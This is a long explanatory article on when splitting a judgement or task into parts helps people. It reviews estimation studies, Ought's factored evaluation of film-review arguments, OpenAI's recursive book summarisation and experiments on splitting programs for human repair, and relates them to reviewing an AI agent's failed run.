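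More generally, if four factors are each typically off by a factor of 2 and the errors are independent, their product is typically off by a factor of about 4 (2 to the power √4). If all four errors are in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 16 (2⁴). Unlike a weighted average, a product is less accurate than its typical part even when the errors are independent. Splitting an estimate into factors therefore helps only if the factors are easier to estimate than the total by enough to make up for this. Even an error of a factor of 16 is a great improvement for someone whose direct guess of the total would be off by a factor of 831, but an error of a factor of 4 is worse for someone whose direct guess would be off by a factor of 1.3.

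### When splitting makes an estimate worse

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, proposed that splitting helps when a quantity is both extreme and very uncertain, because people have little feel for huge numbers. For example, the 1975 paper, which Armstrong co-wrote, misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion, and later papers cited that figure without questioning it.

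They first went back to two earlier studies, including the one with the postcards. Splitting had improved the estimates for all nine extreme and uncertain quantities, and had no overall effect on the other six. They then recruited 280 people through advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper and assigned them at random to whole or split versions of ten new problems. Six of the answers had seven or more digits, and people's whole guesses at these varied widely. The other four had at most four digits. The error ratios below are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few wild guesses:

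| Quantity | Whole | Split | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, in inches | 1.82 | 1.41 | Yes |
| US presidents | 1.23 | 1.35 | No |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.89 | 46.77 | Yes |
| Bank failures | 10.45 | 19.50 | No |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 33.88 | 1.70 | Yes |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.76 | 10.96 | No |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 19.95 | 15.85 | No |
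| Car accidents per year | 93.33 | 1.86 | Yes |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.38 | 10.00 | No |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 45.71 | 6.92 | Yes |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. For the large quantities, dividing one ratio by the other gives a median gain of about fourfold. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as nearly 20-fold because they subtracted the ratios instead. For the small quantities, division shows the median error growing by about half, while their figure of 458% again comes from subtraction. The harm was significant only for the question about Argentine immigrants.

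Splitting failed on that question. One of its factors was the population of the United States, and the median estimate of that was off by a factor of nearly two. People also disagreed about each part as much as about the total, so the split had replaced one hard question with several equally hard ones. Splitting also failed for *TV Guide*, although its circulation was a large and uncertain number, because people did not estimate the parts more accurately than the whole.

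The size of the number is therefore only a rough guide. It also depends on the unit, since a distance in inches is a larger number than the same distance in miles. The more basic condition is that people estimate the parts better than the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong require both this and an extreme, uncertain quantity.

Splitting also didn't produce more answers that were nearly right. Across all ten problems, 9.0% of split estimates came within 10% of the true value, compared with 10.9% of whole guesses. Avoiding errors of a factor of 90 helps a lot when only the order of magnitude matters, but splitting may not help someone who needs a precise figure.

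Other studies of estimation give mixed results. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found that splitting had no significant effect on accuracy, whether the experimenter or the participant chose the split. People who estimated the whole directly tended to guess too low, while those who split it tended to end up too high. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, Henrion's participants said the parts were easier to estimate. An organiser therefore can't rely on reviewers' impressions to tell whether a split has made a question easier to answer accurately.

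A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which the forum post quotes at length, found surprisingly little research on splitting from the preceding 25 years, and few studies with a control group that judged the whole. Splitting improved accuracy in some of these. For example, people extrapolated a series of figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. But according to the review, splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when there are so many parts that people get tired.

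### Splitting an estimate in a group

Newer experiments let people split an estimate into parts together. In the preprint *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) asked 125 groups of four to agree on answers to general-knowledge questions in online chatrooms. One question was how many steps there are inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires. One group treated it as a building of 20 floors with 15 steps each, which gave 300, then decided this was too many and settled on 250.

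Raters scored each conversation for how much the group had split the problem. Groups that split it more had smaller errors, though the correlation was weak (−0.20). These groups had not been more accurate before the discussion. A second experiment, with 240 people, is better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers told some groups to split the problem and others to combine their first guesses. The groups told to split the problem did better. In a third experiment, with 160 people, splitting the problem helped more when people did it together than alone.

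This is encouraging for splitting judgements, but less so for giving each part to a different lay reviewer. Everyone in the chatroom knew the whole question and could object to any figure, including the total. A reviewer who sees only the question about step 12 can't object to the other steps or to the overall answer.

### Small tasks take longer but produce fewer mistakes

Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015), in *Break It Down*, tested work that people do step by step instead of estimating. They recruited 110 people online and gave each of them one of three jobs, both whole and as a series of microtasks:

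- 42 people added up ten prices on a receipt. In the split version they saw one price at a time and added it to a running total.
- 28 people sorted seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained. In the split version they compared two lines at a time, and the software worked out the order.
- 40 people transcribed about 30 seconds of an audiobook. In the split version they received five shorter clips.

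Splitting reduced errors across the three jobs, and the difference was highly significant. For receipts, Cheng and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that about 10% of totals were wrong when the job was done whole and 5% when it was split. They suggest that the extra steps replaced some of the work people would otherwise have done in their heads. On average, 77% of participants also found the split version easier.

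The split version took longer for receipts and sorting, but not significantly longer for transcription, perhaps because people were already pausing the recording to transcribe it in pieces. A whole receipt took about 55 seconds. Splitting it added about 42 seconds according to the paper's text, but 19 according to its statistical model. Either way, splitting added less time than doing the sum a second time would, so the lower error rate may well justify it.

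The evidence on interruptions is weaker. In half the tasks, the software stopped people eight times and made them solve a small addition problem before they could continue. This seemed to slow down the whole jobs but not the split ones, though the difference between the two effects was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.10). A separate test found that interruptions slowed down people adding a whole receipt. Interruptions had no detectable effect on the number of mistakes in either version.

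Each person did all the parts alone and in one session, so the experiment provides little evidence about handing the parts to strangers. Handing over the running total would be risky, because one wrong addition makes every later total wrong.

### From quantities to causes

Reviewers of a failed agent have to reason from an effect back to its cause. Burns and Pearl (1980), in *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments*, tested whether splitting a judgement helps with this kind of reasoning. They asked 107 undergraduates paired yes-or-no questions, such as whether their mother had blue eyes and whether they did themselves. 58 graduate students then estimated how the undergraduates had answered.

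For half the pairs, a graduate student worked backwards, directly estimating what share of the blue-eyed undergraduates had a blue-eyed mother. For the other half, they estimated three parts that run from cause to effect: the share of mothers with blue eyes, the share of those mothers' children with blue eyes, and the share of other mothers' children with blue eyes. Bayes' theorem then gives the share of blue-eyed undergraduates with a blue-eyed mother. If the three parts are 30%, 60% and 20%, then 18% of all the undergraduates have blue eyes and a blue-eyed mother, and 14% have blue eyes without a blue-eyed mother. The share is therefore 18 out of 32, or 56%.

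The calculated estimates were about as accurate as the direct ones. Only nine comparisons showed a significant difference, and the calculated estimate was better in five of them. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports a better result for splitting. In its two experiments, business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions. Probabilities that the researchers calculated from the students' answers about related events were more accurate than the students' direct estimates, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. Neither study tested judgements about what had caused one particular event, which is what a reviewer of step 12 has to decide.

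Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic's *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (1989) studied a task closer to review, in which people were given an answer to an estimation problem and trained to check it by splitting the problem themselves. They learned to construct useful splits, but wrong beliefs about the facts they used could seriously bias the result. Similarly, a lay reviewer who misunderstands what one of an agent's tools does could reach a wrong judgement even with well-chosen questions.

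Splitting suits the estimation problems better than it suits a failed run, for two reasons. First, the number of postcards is by definition the number of participants times the average each sent, so the split itself is correct. No such identity guarantees that the four questions about step 12 capture what caused the failure. Second, numerical errors can offset one another, as Student A's did, whereas one wrong "no" is enough to reject a true claim about step 12.

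A yes-or-no question about a cause has no equivalent of an extreme number, but the parts must still be easier to answer than the whole. An organiser can test whether they are. MacGregor and Armstrong advise first trying an estimation problem on 20 people and comparing how much their answers vary for the whole and for the parts. When the question is about a cause, agreement among reviewers does not show that they are right, so the trial should use runs where a rerun has already established the cause.

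The organiser can also handle some parts without the reviewers. MacGregor and Armstrong point out that, outside an experiment, anyone who needs the population of the United States can look it up. Similarly, software can often find where an agent reused the figure from step 12. But it can't look up whether a corrected figure would have made the run succeed, so the reviewers would still have to answer the hardest of the four questions.

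## Arguments about film reviews judged one step at a time

In most of the estimation experiments, one person worked through all the parts. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which Ought published in January 2020, describes an experiment that gave the parts to different people and tried to keep each of them from seeing the rest. The experiment followed the game with music reviews, in which the trees of questions had grown very large. Ought had decided to go back to trees with a single layer, and the new experiment was much like one strategy on its list, in which experts write out a complete argument at the start for other people to check.

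### From a review to a tree of claims

The experts were Ought employees who had read the whole text. One expert wrote a root claim about a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false, and that opinion served as the reference answer. The expert then argued for the claim, whether true or false, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added rebuttals, which could only be quotations, chosen to show that a step did not hold or that a supporting quotation was out of context.

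Each claim came in three versions:

- At depth 0, participants saw the root claim and nothing else.
- At depth 1, they saw the root claim with up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 characters of rebuttals, and judged how likely the claim was.
- At depth 2, subclaims stood between the root claim and the quotations. Some participants judged how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with its quotations and rebuttals, and judged how likely that subclaim was.

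Ought made 51 trees and analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of these, 24 had true root claims and 25 had false ones. The participants made 2,722 judgements: 826 on the bare claims, 344 at depth 1, and 1,552 on the 207 steps at depth 2. Because Ought had few participants, many judged several steps of the same tree. Ought asked them whether they had gained context from doing so, and excluded their judgements if they had.

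### From probabilities to a verdict

Suppose four people put the probability of a step at 20%, 70%, 90% and 90%. Ought used two settings, a percentile and a threshold, to decide whether such a step passes. The percentile determines which value in the range of answers is used. The 50th percentile is the median, here 80%, and the 1st percentile is close to the lowest answer, here 21.5%. The step passes if that value exceeds the threshold. This step passes with the median and a threshold of 75%, but the single low answer makes it fail with the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%.

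Ought then applied the weakest-link rule to each tree, so one mistakenly rejected step was enough to lose a true claim.

Ought considered it worse to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. For each depth separately, it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%:

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
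|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 59% | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30 | 69% | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1 | 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, 10 of the 11 accepted claims were true, which is a good result for people who had never seen the review. But they also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

People who saw only the claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median answer was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when Ought made them choose, they were right about only 20 of the 51. General knowledge of films therefore doesn't explain the better results at depths 1 and 2. However, the table gives depth 0 an accuracy of 0.55, while rejecting every claim would score 0.51. The difference is probably due to Ought choosing the settings after seeing the answers, as it did for all the settings in the table.

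### How much depends on the settings

Other settings gave much worse results from the same depth-2 judgements. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, precision was again 0.60, accuracy was 0.55, and recall was only 0.25. Accepting every claim would have given a precision of 0.49, so these settings were only slightly better than no review. Some small changes did little harm, such as raising the threshold from 23% to 29% at the 1st percentile, which lowered accuracy only to 0.67. But Ought found that few combinations gave both high precision and high accuracy, and an organiser starting on a new kind of text would not know which to pick.

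Unlike a majority vote, the best setting at depth 2 lets one sceptic reject a whole tree. It probably worked because the participants leaned towards belief. Their average answer was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert considered the claim false. Because participants shared this error, adding more voters to a majority would not have removed it. With a veto, however, the result depends on the lowest answer, which tends to be lower when more people judge a step. Ought did not control how many people judged each step beyond the minimum of four, so some steps may have failed merely because more people judged them.

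The answers still contained some information. At the 25th percentile, nine of the trees with false root claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the trees with true root claims. An organiser who rejected only those ten trees would have an accuracy of 0.65, a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.59. This rule is nearly as accurate as the best setting but makes the opposite kind of mistake, accepting 16 of the 25 false claims. Nobody fixed this cut-off in advance either.

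Ought could not show that depth 2 was better than depth 1, even though depth 2 took four and a half times as many judgements. Accuracy was 0.65 at depth 1 and 0.69 at depth 2, a difference of about two trees. The two figures also cover slightly different sets of claims, since the counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, although Ought says it restricted the analysis to 49. Without the two extra trees, accuracy at depth 1 would be between 0.63 and 0.67. Depth-2 participants who judged the root claim also had more to read, because they saw up to 400 characters of subclaims instead of 200 characters of quotations.

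### What a short extract leaves out

Ought examined the mistakes one by one, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that passed (though a precision of 0.60 implies eight) and twelve true claims that failed.

One cause was quotations that mislead without their context. An expert wrote the false claim that a film features a group of high-school activists, and supported it with two quotations from the review, one calling the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the other mentioning "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, which was clear from details in the full review, such as one activist being a college graduate. But these details were scattered, and the second expert could not fit them into a short quotation. Ought describes the general pattern as a claim that is more than 60% likely given the quotation alone,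 but less than 10% likely given the whole text. A 200-character rebuttal often can't correct the false impression when the relevant context is spread over a 5,000-character review.

A reviewer of a failed agent can be misled in the same way. If she sees only step 12 and a later note where the agent recorded the wrong revenue figure, she will conclude that later steps relied on it. She would need to see the step where the agent discarded the figure to know that they didn't.

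Missing evidence caused a different kind of mistake. Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the whole world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer stressed the film's political view of Chinese history, stressed its criticism of Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Together these sound convincing, but none of them establishes that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. A careful participant could have noticed the gap, but those who judged this step did not. The second expert could see the flaw but could not point it out, because no sentence in the review could be used to show that the evidence was missing.

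Overlooked gaps of this kind were part of the reason eight of the nine false claims passed. A trace has a similar gap because it doesn't include a run with step 12 corrected.

Loss of context also made people reject true claims. A review may convey that a film is good through a whole paragraph of description in which no single sentence praises it, and an expert can't turn that into a few convincing quotations. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the twelve rejections. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees also contributed substantially to eight of the twelve. In eight of the 21 trees that Ought examined, the root claim was not clearly true or false, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable disagreements with the reference answer.

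Ought suggested letting the second expert write rebuttals in their own words, each supported by quotations and open to a further rebuttal. This would have exposed the flaw in the claim about China. But these rebuttals could be false, so other people would have to check them, which makes the tree larger. Ought had not tried this or its other proposed remedies when it published the results.

### Nobody read the whole review and then judged

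The experiment had no group of lay readers who judged the root claim after reading a whole review. Participants had no evidence at depth 0 and a few lines of quotation at depth 1. The results therefore show that selected extracts are better than no evidence, but not whether splitting the judgement is better than reading the whole review.

For texts this short, reading the whole text would probably have been better and taken less time. At depth 2, Ought collected about 32 judgements per tree, each with a written explanation. At one minute each, which is probably an underestimate, that is 32 minutes of work. A person can read 5,000 characters in about four minutes, so eight people could have read the whole review in the same total time.

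Ought used short reviews to stand in for texts that nobody has time to read, and hoped eventually to check claims about entire collections of books. A comparison group that read the whole review would still have been useful for measuring how much accuracy people lose when they see only extracts.

The choice of claims is another reason not to generalise. The same employee wrote each claim and its tree, knew the purpose of the experiment, and was told to choose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. Ought lists this among the study's flaws, along with the settings it chose afterwards, and calls the analysis exploratory.

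### Passing a problem from stranger to stranger

Ought had already seen how much lost context can hinder people who have to produce an answer. In late 2018 it ran a relay in which programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. Each person worked for ten minutes, then left their notes and code for the next person. According to Ought, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 problems, solving four in about 47 hours of total work.

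The relay is weak evidence that such problems can't be split. Ought estimated that one of its players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, and the average problem received about 70 minutes in total, so many chains may have been too short. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone either, which Ought said made it hard to blame the splitting for the failures. It did find that people needed several attempts to learn to help the next player instead of making as much progress as they could themselves. They also couldn't be sure that the code strangers had left them was correct. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one problem and failed, probably in part because a single faulty line was hard to find in ten minutes.

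In the same period, groups of seven to ten people tried to answer reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance test, by splitting them into subquestions. In most trials, each person had 90 seconds per subquestion. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one to two hours. Ought thought participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time. But it also thought the time limit had made them frantic, so it came to prefer limiting how much each person could read, as it did with the film reviews.

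### Wentworth's objection

In August 2022, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, criticised the whole approach, which he called problem factorisation, in a post he described as a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions. He argued that companies would profit enormously if they could divide any intellectual task into small independent pieces, yet large organisations remain bad at this despite trying for a long time. He attributes this to the difficulty of finding good places to divide a problem and of getting what one person knows across to another. He does not think selfishness is the main cause, since most people in bureaucracies mean well.

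Wentworth gives the example of a lawyer drafting a contract for a business owner. The lawyer knows the law and the owner knows what the business needs, but Wentworth expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a much better one than the two of them together. He accepts that some work divides well, as on an assembly line, but argues that a plan to make AI safe by splitting every problem fails if people can't split even one essential problem. He also cites a participant in the relay, who told him that people spent their turns catching up and repeating work until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle alone.

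Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that companies are a poor comparison for the AI systems these plans involve. Employees have different interests, and they are expensive, so a company can't afford many people whose only job is to coordinate the others. Copies of one AI model could share a goal and cost little. Wentworth answered that startups he had worked at, with about 20 people who largely shared a goal, still had plenty of coordination problems.

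Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, added that designers could work out an elaborate procedure once and have every copy of the model follow it, whereas a company has to train each employee separately. He thought the relay players would probably have done much better with a procedure agreed in advance. Before the relay began, he had predicted that ten minutes would be too short for one of the puzzles, so the failure did not change his mind about the general idea. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, but said that if so much depends on them, researchers should make them central to their proposals and test them on people now.

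Of these replies, the one about cheap copies with a shared goal doesn't help an organiser who has to hire lay reviewers. Working out a procedure once does help, because the organiser can reuse it for every failed run. In support of this, one relay player recalled making the most progress when the notes set him a clear, self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Wentworth's objection is also stronger against a plan that has to split every problem than against an organiser who has to split only one kind, because the organiser doesn't need a general theory of which problems divide well. But the objection does apply to any subtask whose answer depends on the rest of the trace. The film reviews are better evidence for this than the relay, where people may have failed because the puzzles were too hard or their turns too short. In the film reviews, the participants who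 accepted the claim about high-school activists drew a reasonable conclusion from what they could see.

### What Ought did afterwards

Ought had planned experiments with deeper trees and longer texts, and expected a tree of depth 5 to be reliable for more claims than one of depth 2. It published no such experiment. Evans (2020) announced the film-review results in a forum post, *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Dai, who found the results not very conclusive and could find no follow-up, later asked there whether they were the last.

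In August 2022, Ought told members of the public who asked about its work that choosing the right task had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or they should have simplified the task further. Their findings seemed brittle and unlikely to carry over to real use. They preferred to build a product because it gave them a definite task and users who would notice mistakes.

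The product was Elicit, which had by then become a research assistant. Ought still split tasks into pieces, but gave the pieces to language models. For instance, to find out whether a medical study was double-blind, the software could ask whether the participants knew who was receiving the treatment, and whether the researchers knew. It could split the question about participants further, down to whether a particular paragraph mentions a placebo. Ought also released software and a tutorial for building such chains of questions, according to its *Updates*.

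In September 2023, Ought (2023) announced that Elicit had become a separate company with $9 million in funding. Most of the staff had moved there, and Ought expected to do very little for the next few years.

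## Book summaries and computer programs checked in pieces

A person can read one of Ought's film reviews in about four minutes, but a typical book takes more than 12 hours. In 2021 a team at OpenAI wanted to train GPT-3, a language model, to summarise whole novels by learning from people's judgements. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues estimated in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) that people who had to read every book in full could summarise at most 2,000 in the time it took to provide 100,000 judgements and sample summaries of short pieces. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), the team chose the task to test ways of supervising AI work that people find difficult or slow to evaluate.

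### A tree of summaries

A program cut each book into about 200 passages. It cut by length, preferably at a line break, and took no account of the plot. The model summarised each passage, then summarised batches of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left. A typical tree had four levels (a token is a word or part of a word, so 600 tokens are roughly 450 words):

| Level | Summaries per book | What the labeller read | Maximum length of summary |
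|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | About 200 | About 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| Section | About 20 | 10 to 13 passage summaries | 192 tokens |
| Part | About 3 | Up to 8 section summaries | 384 tokens |
| Whole book | 1 | The summaries of the parts | 384 tokens |

The labellers were fluent English speakers whom OpenAI trained and paid by the hour. They either wrote a summary or chose the better of two that the model had written, and the model learned from both their summaries and their choices. For a single passage, writing a summary took about six and a half minutes including reading, and a comparison took about two minutes.

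Labellers also saw earlier summaries from the same level, so they knew roughly what had happened so far. But they did not see the book when judging summaries above the passage level. Wu and colleagues told them to judge each summary only against the text the model had worked from. A section summary that repeated a factual mistake from a passage summary therefore counted as accurate.

The team considered letting labellers consult the book when the summaries seemed confusing or contradictory. It decided against this partly because the GPT-3 models could take in only 2,048 tokens at once and partly because it would have complicated the software and made the labellers' task harder.

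### Ratings from people who had read the book

The researchers tested the finished model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a website for readers. These books were too recent for GPT-3 to have seen in training. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The two labellers agreed nearly 80% of the time when they compared the models' summaries with one another.

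Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, which OpenAI describes as similar to the average human-written summary, and just over 15% received a 5. With three summaries for each of 40 books, 5% is about six summaries. The paper's abstract gives the figure as about 5% of books, which would be two. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than human-written ones. The model did better on non-fiction, and all six non-fiction books were among the 11 with the highest ratings.

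These ratings measure the quality of the model's work, but they don't directly measure how well someone who has seen only the summaries of the parts can judge the final summary. Measuring that would have required a second group to rate the same 120 summaries without reading the books. The closest evidence is that the whole-book summaries received significantly lower ratings than the summaries at any single level of the tree, which labellers had judged only against the text below them. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that had accumulated up the tree. Good ratings for the separate steps were therefore a poor guide to the quality of the result.

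### How mistakes grew towards the top

In a tree with four levels, a detail reaches the final summary only if it is kept in all four rounds of summarising. Its chances of being kept in each round multiply, as the chances of a right answer did for the four questions about step 12. Wu and colleagues report that errors compounded at each level.

Some errors arose because a passage was misleading without its context, a problem Ought had also found with short quotations. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he was proposing marriage. A labeller who saw the same passage could easily have approved this, and nobody at a higher level had the text needed to correct it.

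Whether an outsider can detect an error depends on the kind of error. Readers rated one summary of the novel *In an Instant* 2 out of 7. In it, a girl called Mo dies in a crash and later notices her mother standing alone at a wedding, so anyone can see that something is wrong. The summary also says that a boy called Oz is Vance's brother, but only someone who knows the book would spot that he is the brother of the dead narrator, Finn.

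Omissions are harder still to detect. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. A labeller would notice this because she already knows he was president, but she has no such knowledge about the characters in a new novel. Wu and colleagues also describe omissions that don't come from a mistake in any single summary. A novel may build up resentment between two people through small details in many chapters, each too minor for a chapter summary, even though the resentment is a main theme. In a detective story, the importance of an early detail may become clear only at the end.

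Knowing the purpose of the whole task can help with each part. In a small test with 100 questions about books and films, Wu and colleagues gave the model the question at every level and asked it to answer or pass along anything relevant. By the researchers' own count, 29 of the final texts contained a correct answer, compared with 10 of the ordinary summaries. This method requires a new tree for each question.

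The summaries also often read like lists of events. More training at the upper levels should in theory have fixed this, but training on the whole tree worked no better than training on only the first section of each book and its passages. The researchers did not know why, but one possible explanation they gave was that labellers agreed with one another less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. In any split review, poor work at the bottom may therefore also make people worse judges higher up, whereas the simple multiplication assumes that their accuracy stays the same.

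### Judging summaries without the book

*SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) used summaries from the same OpenAI models to study how people judge coherence. Three online workers first rated 100 book summaries as wholes, from 1 to 5. Their agreement was very low, with an alpha of 0.19, and the ratings correlated more strongly with grammatical mistakes than with gaps in the story.

The researchers then split the task. Workers read each summary a few sentences at a time, with the preceding text in view, and marked specific faults, such as a character who appears without an introduction. Workers' agreement on whether a segment contained a coherence error was 0.69, compared with 0.90 among three of the paper's authors, who served as experts. But the workers for the split task had also passed a qualifying test and received individual feedback, and they were answering a simpler question than "how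 coherent is this, from 1 to 5?"

The errors that individual workers marked were mostly real, but each worker missed many, so Goyal and colleagues counted an error if any of the three workers had marked it. This rule suits tasks in which reviewers miss errors more often than they raise false alarms.

Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, reused the tree with GPT-4 on 100 newly published books and compared it with a method that goes through a book in order and keeps updating one summary. Four professional proofreaders, who had not read the books, marked 353 confusing places in the tree's summaries and 840 in the others. The researchers had thought the tree might be less coherent, because the model summarises later passages without knowing what came before. The tree's summaries were less detailed, and some proofreaders preferred the extra detail in the others.

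Omissions were the most common fault with both methods. But the proofreaders could mark an omission only if it left a visible gap, such as a "mysterious man" whom the summary never identifies. A summary that leaves out a whole subplot may still read well. Chang and colleagues did not measure accuracy, because the books' length made this too difficult.

Checking summaries against the books is still expensive. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) adds passages from the original text when a model merges summaries, much as Wu and colleagues had considered doing for labellers. Its human evaluation covers a single book. The paper cites figures of $200 to $250 and ten hours of work per book, excluding reading time.

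Researchers therefore often have a model do the checking. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), a language model compares each sentence of a summary with an excerpt from the novel and looks for faults such as wrong names or unsupported claims. This check covers only what the summary includes, so finding omissions requires a separate check. It is also unclear how far to trust the model's judgements. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some studies judged language models about as good as humans at recognising faithful summaries, while others found no statistically significant result.

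### Splitting a program so that people can repair it

People can test a computer program by running it. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to repair faulty programs that GPT-4 had written for programming-contest problems. Some people received the original program, and others received a version that GPT-4 had split into functions (named blocks of code that each do one job), with a short description of each.

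The researchers scored a split by how much it helped people in practice. While someone repaired a program, they tracked the share of tests it passed. The score, which they call assistive value, is the area under that curve:

η = ∫₀ᵀ (share of tests passed at time t) dt

Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests until someone finds the bug, and all of them afterwards. A split that lets someone find the bug 10 minutes into a 30-minute session scores 0.4 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 24. A split that delays the discovery until minute 25 scores 0.4 × 25 + 1 × 5 = 15. Splits therefore score higher when they lead to better or faster repairs.

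Participants first repaired programs that several models had split in different ways, and noted what had helped or hindered them. The researchers used these results to choose five pairs of better and worse splits as examples for GPT-4. For each new program, GPT-4 criticised a first split, revised it, and picked the best of several candidates.

Programmers who were shown two splits and asked to choose without doing the repair picked the more useful one 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-4, with its examples, chose correctly 78.1% of the time. Smaller pieces were not necessarily better. A mechanical rule that turned every loop and condition into its own function produced the simplest pieces, but these helped people less than GPT-4's did.

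Useful splits often separated special cases from the main logic. One program had to predict the winner of a game with piles of stones, and its original version put several special cases into one long condition. GPT-4 moved two of them into their own functions, and participants quickly realised that a third was missing.

### What the programmers gained

The study had 30 participants, mostly college students, who worked for 177 hours in total. The 11 experts could solve problems that LeetCode, a practice website for programmers, classes as hard, and six of them had won medals at national or international olympiads. The 19 non-experts could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones, which makes them junior reviewers, not lay ones. The test set contained 30 programs, and nobody repaired the same one twice. These are the shares of programs that passed every test after repair, with the counts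 they imply:

| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 30.0% (9 of 30) | 56.7% (17 of 30) |
| Split program | 63.3% (19 of 30) | 90.0% (27 of 30) |
| Speed-up from splitting | 3.3 times | 2.4 times |

The paper's claim that non-experts solved "33.3% more problems" refers to percentage points, and they actually repaired more than twice as many programs. The speed-up compares the time taken to reach the same quality. Non-experts took 40 minutes to pass an average of 68% of tests with the original programs, and 12 minutes with the split ones. The gains in repairs and speed were statistically significant for both groups.

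Experts gained just as many percentage points from splitting as non-experts did, so the gap between the groups stayed at about 27 points. Non-experts with the split version caught up only with experts who didn't have it. GPT-4 does the splitting and nobody has to prepare each new program by hand, so an organisation that employs experts has good reason to give them the split version too.

The comparison with unassisted experts is also imprecise, since it rests on 19 repairs by non-experts and 17 by experts. If the results for different programs are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 18 percentage points in the experts' favour to 31 in the non-experts'. The rise from 9 repairs to 19 among non-experts is much stronger evidence that splitting helped.

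Wen and colleagues found that splitting helped most with hard problems and little with easy ones. They classified problems by how long non-experts took to repair the programs, so some may have counted as hard only because the person repairing them happened to do badly, and the next attempt would have gone better anyway. It is also unclear how long people persisted. The instructions let participants stop after 30 minutes, but those without the split reportedly spent more than an hour on repairs.

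Each person worked on the whole problem, as in most of the estimation experiments, and could move between the contest question, the full program and every function. The study is therefore good evidence that a well-chosen split helps one person understand a long piece of work, but not that strangers could each check one function.

### Parts that can be run and parts that can only be read

The programming experiment used tests at three points. Before anyone saw a split program, software checked that it gave the same outputs as the original on the test cases. During the repair, participants could run the code on their own inputs. A set of hidden tests showed them when the whole program was right.

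The labellers of book summaries had no equivalent of any of these. They could trace a statement in the final summary back down the tree to the passage it came from, which works well for checking what a summary includes but can't reveal what it omits. A reviewer has to know the book to notice that something important is missing.

Testing the parts would not have been enough for programs either. One program had to work out whether a set of switches could open every door in a building, where each switch controls several doors. The program was wrong because it dealt with each door separately, although the doors depend on one another. A function that changes a single door can work perfectly in such a program. The split helped because it showed the plan of the whole program, and participants noticed the flaw from the way the functions fitted together.

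The hidden tests also made the task easier than most reviews, because participants never had to decide for themselves whether a program was correct. Wen and colleagues did not study reviewers who have to judge a new program without a complete set of tests, and they did not test programs with the kind of subtle errors people tend to overlook. When GPT-4 judged whether its own programs were correct without running them, splitting raised its accuracy from 10.2% to 42.9% on one set of problems, which is still very low for a yes-or-no question.

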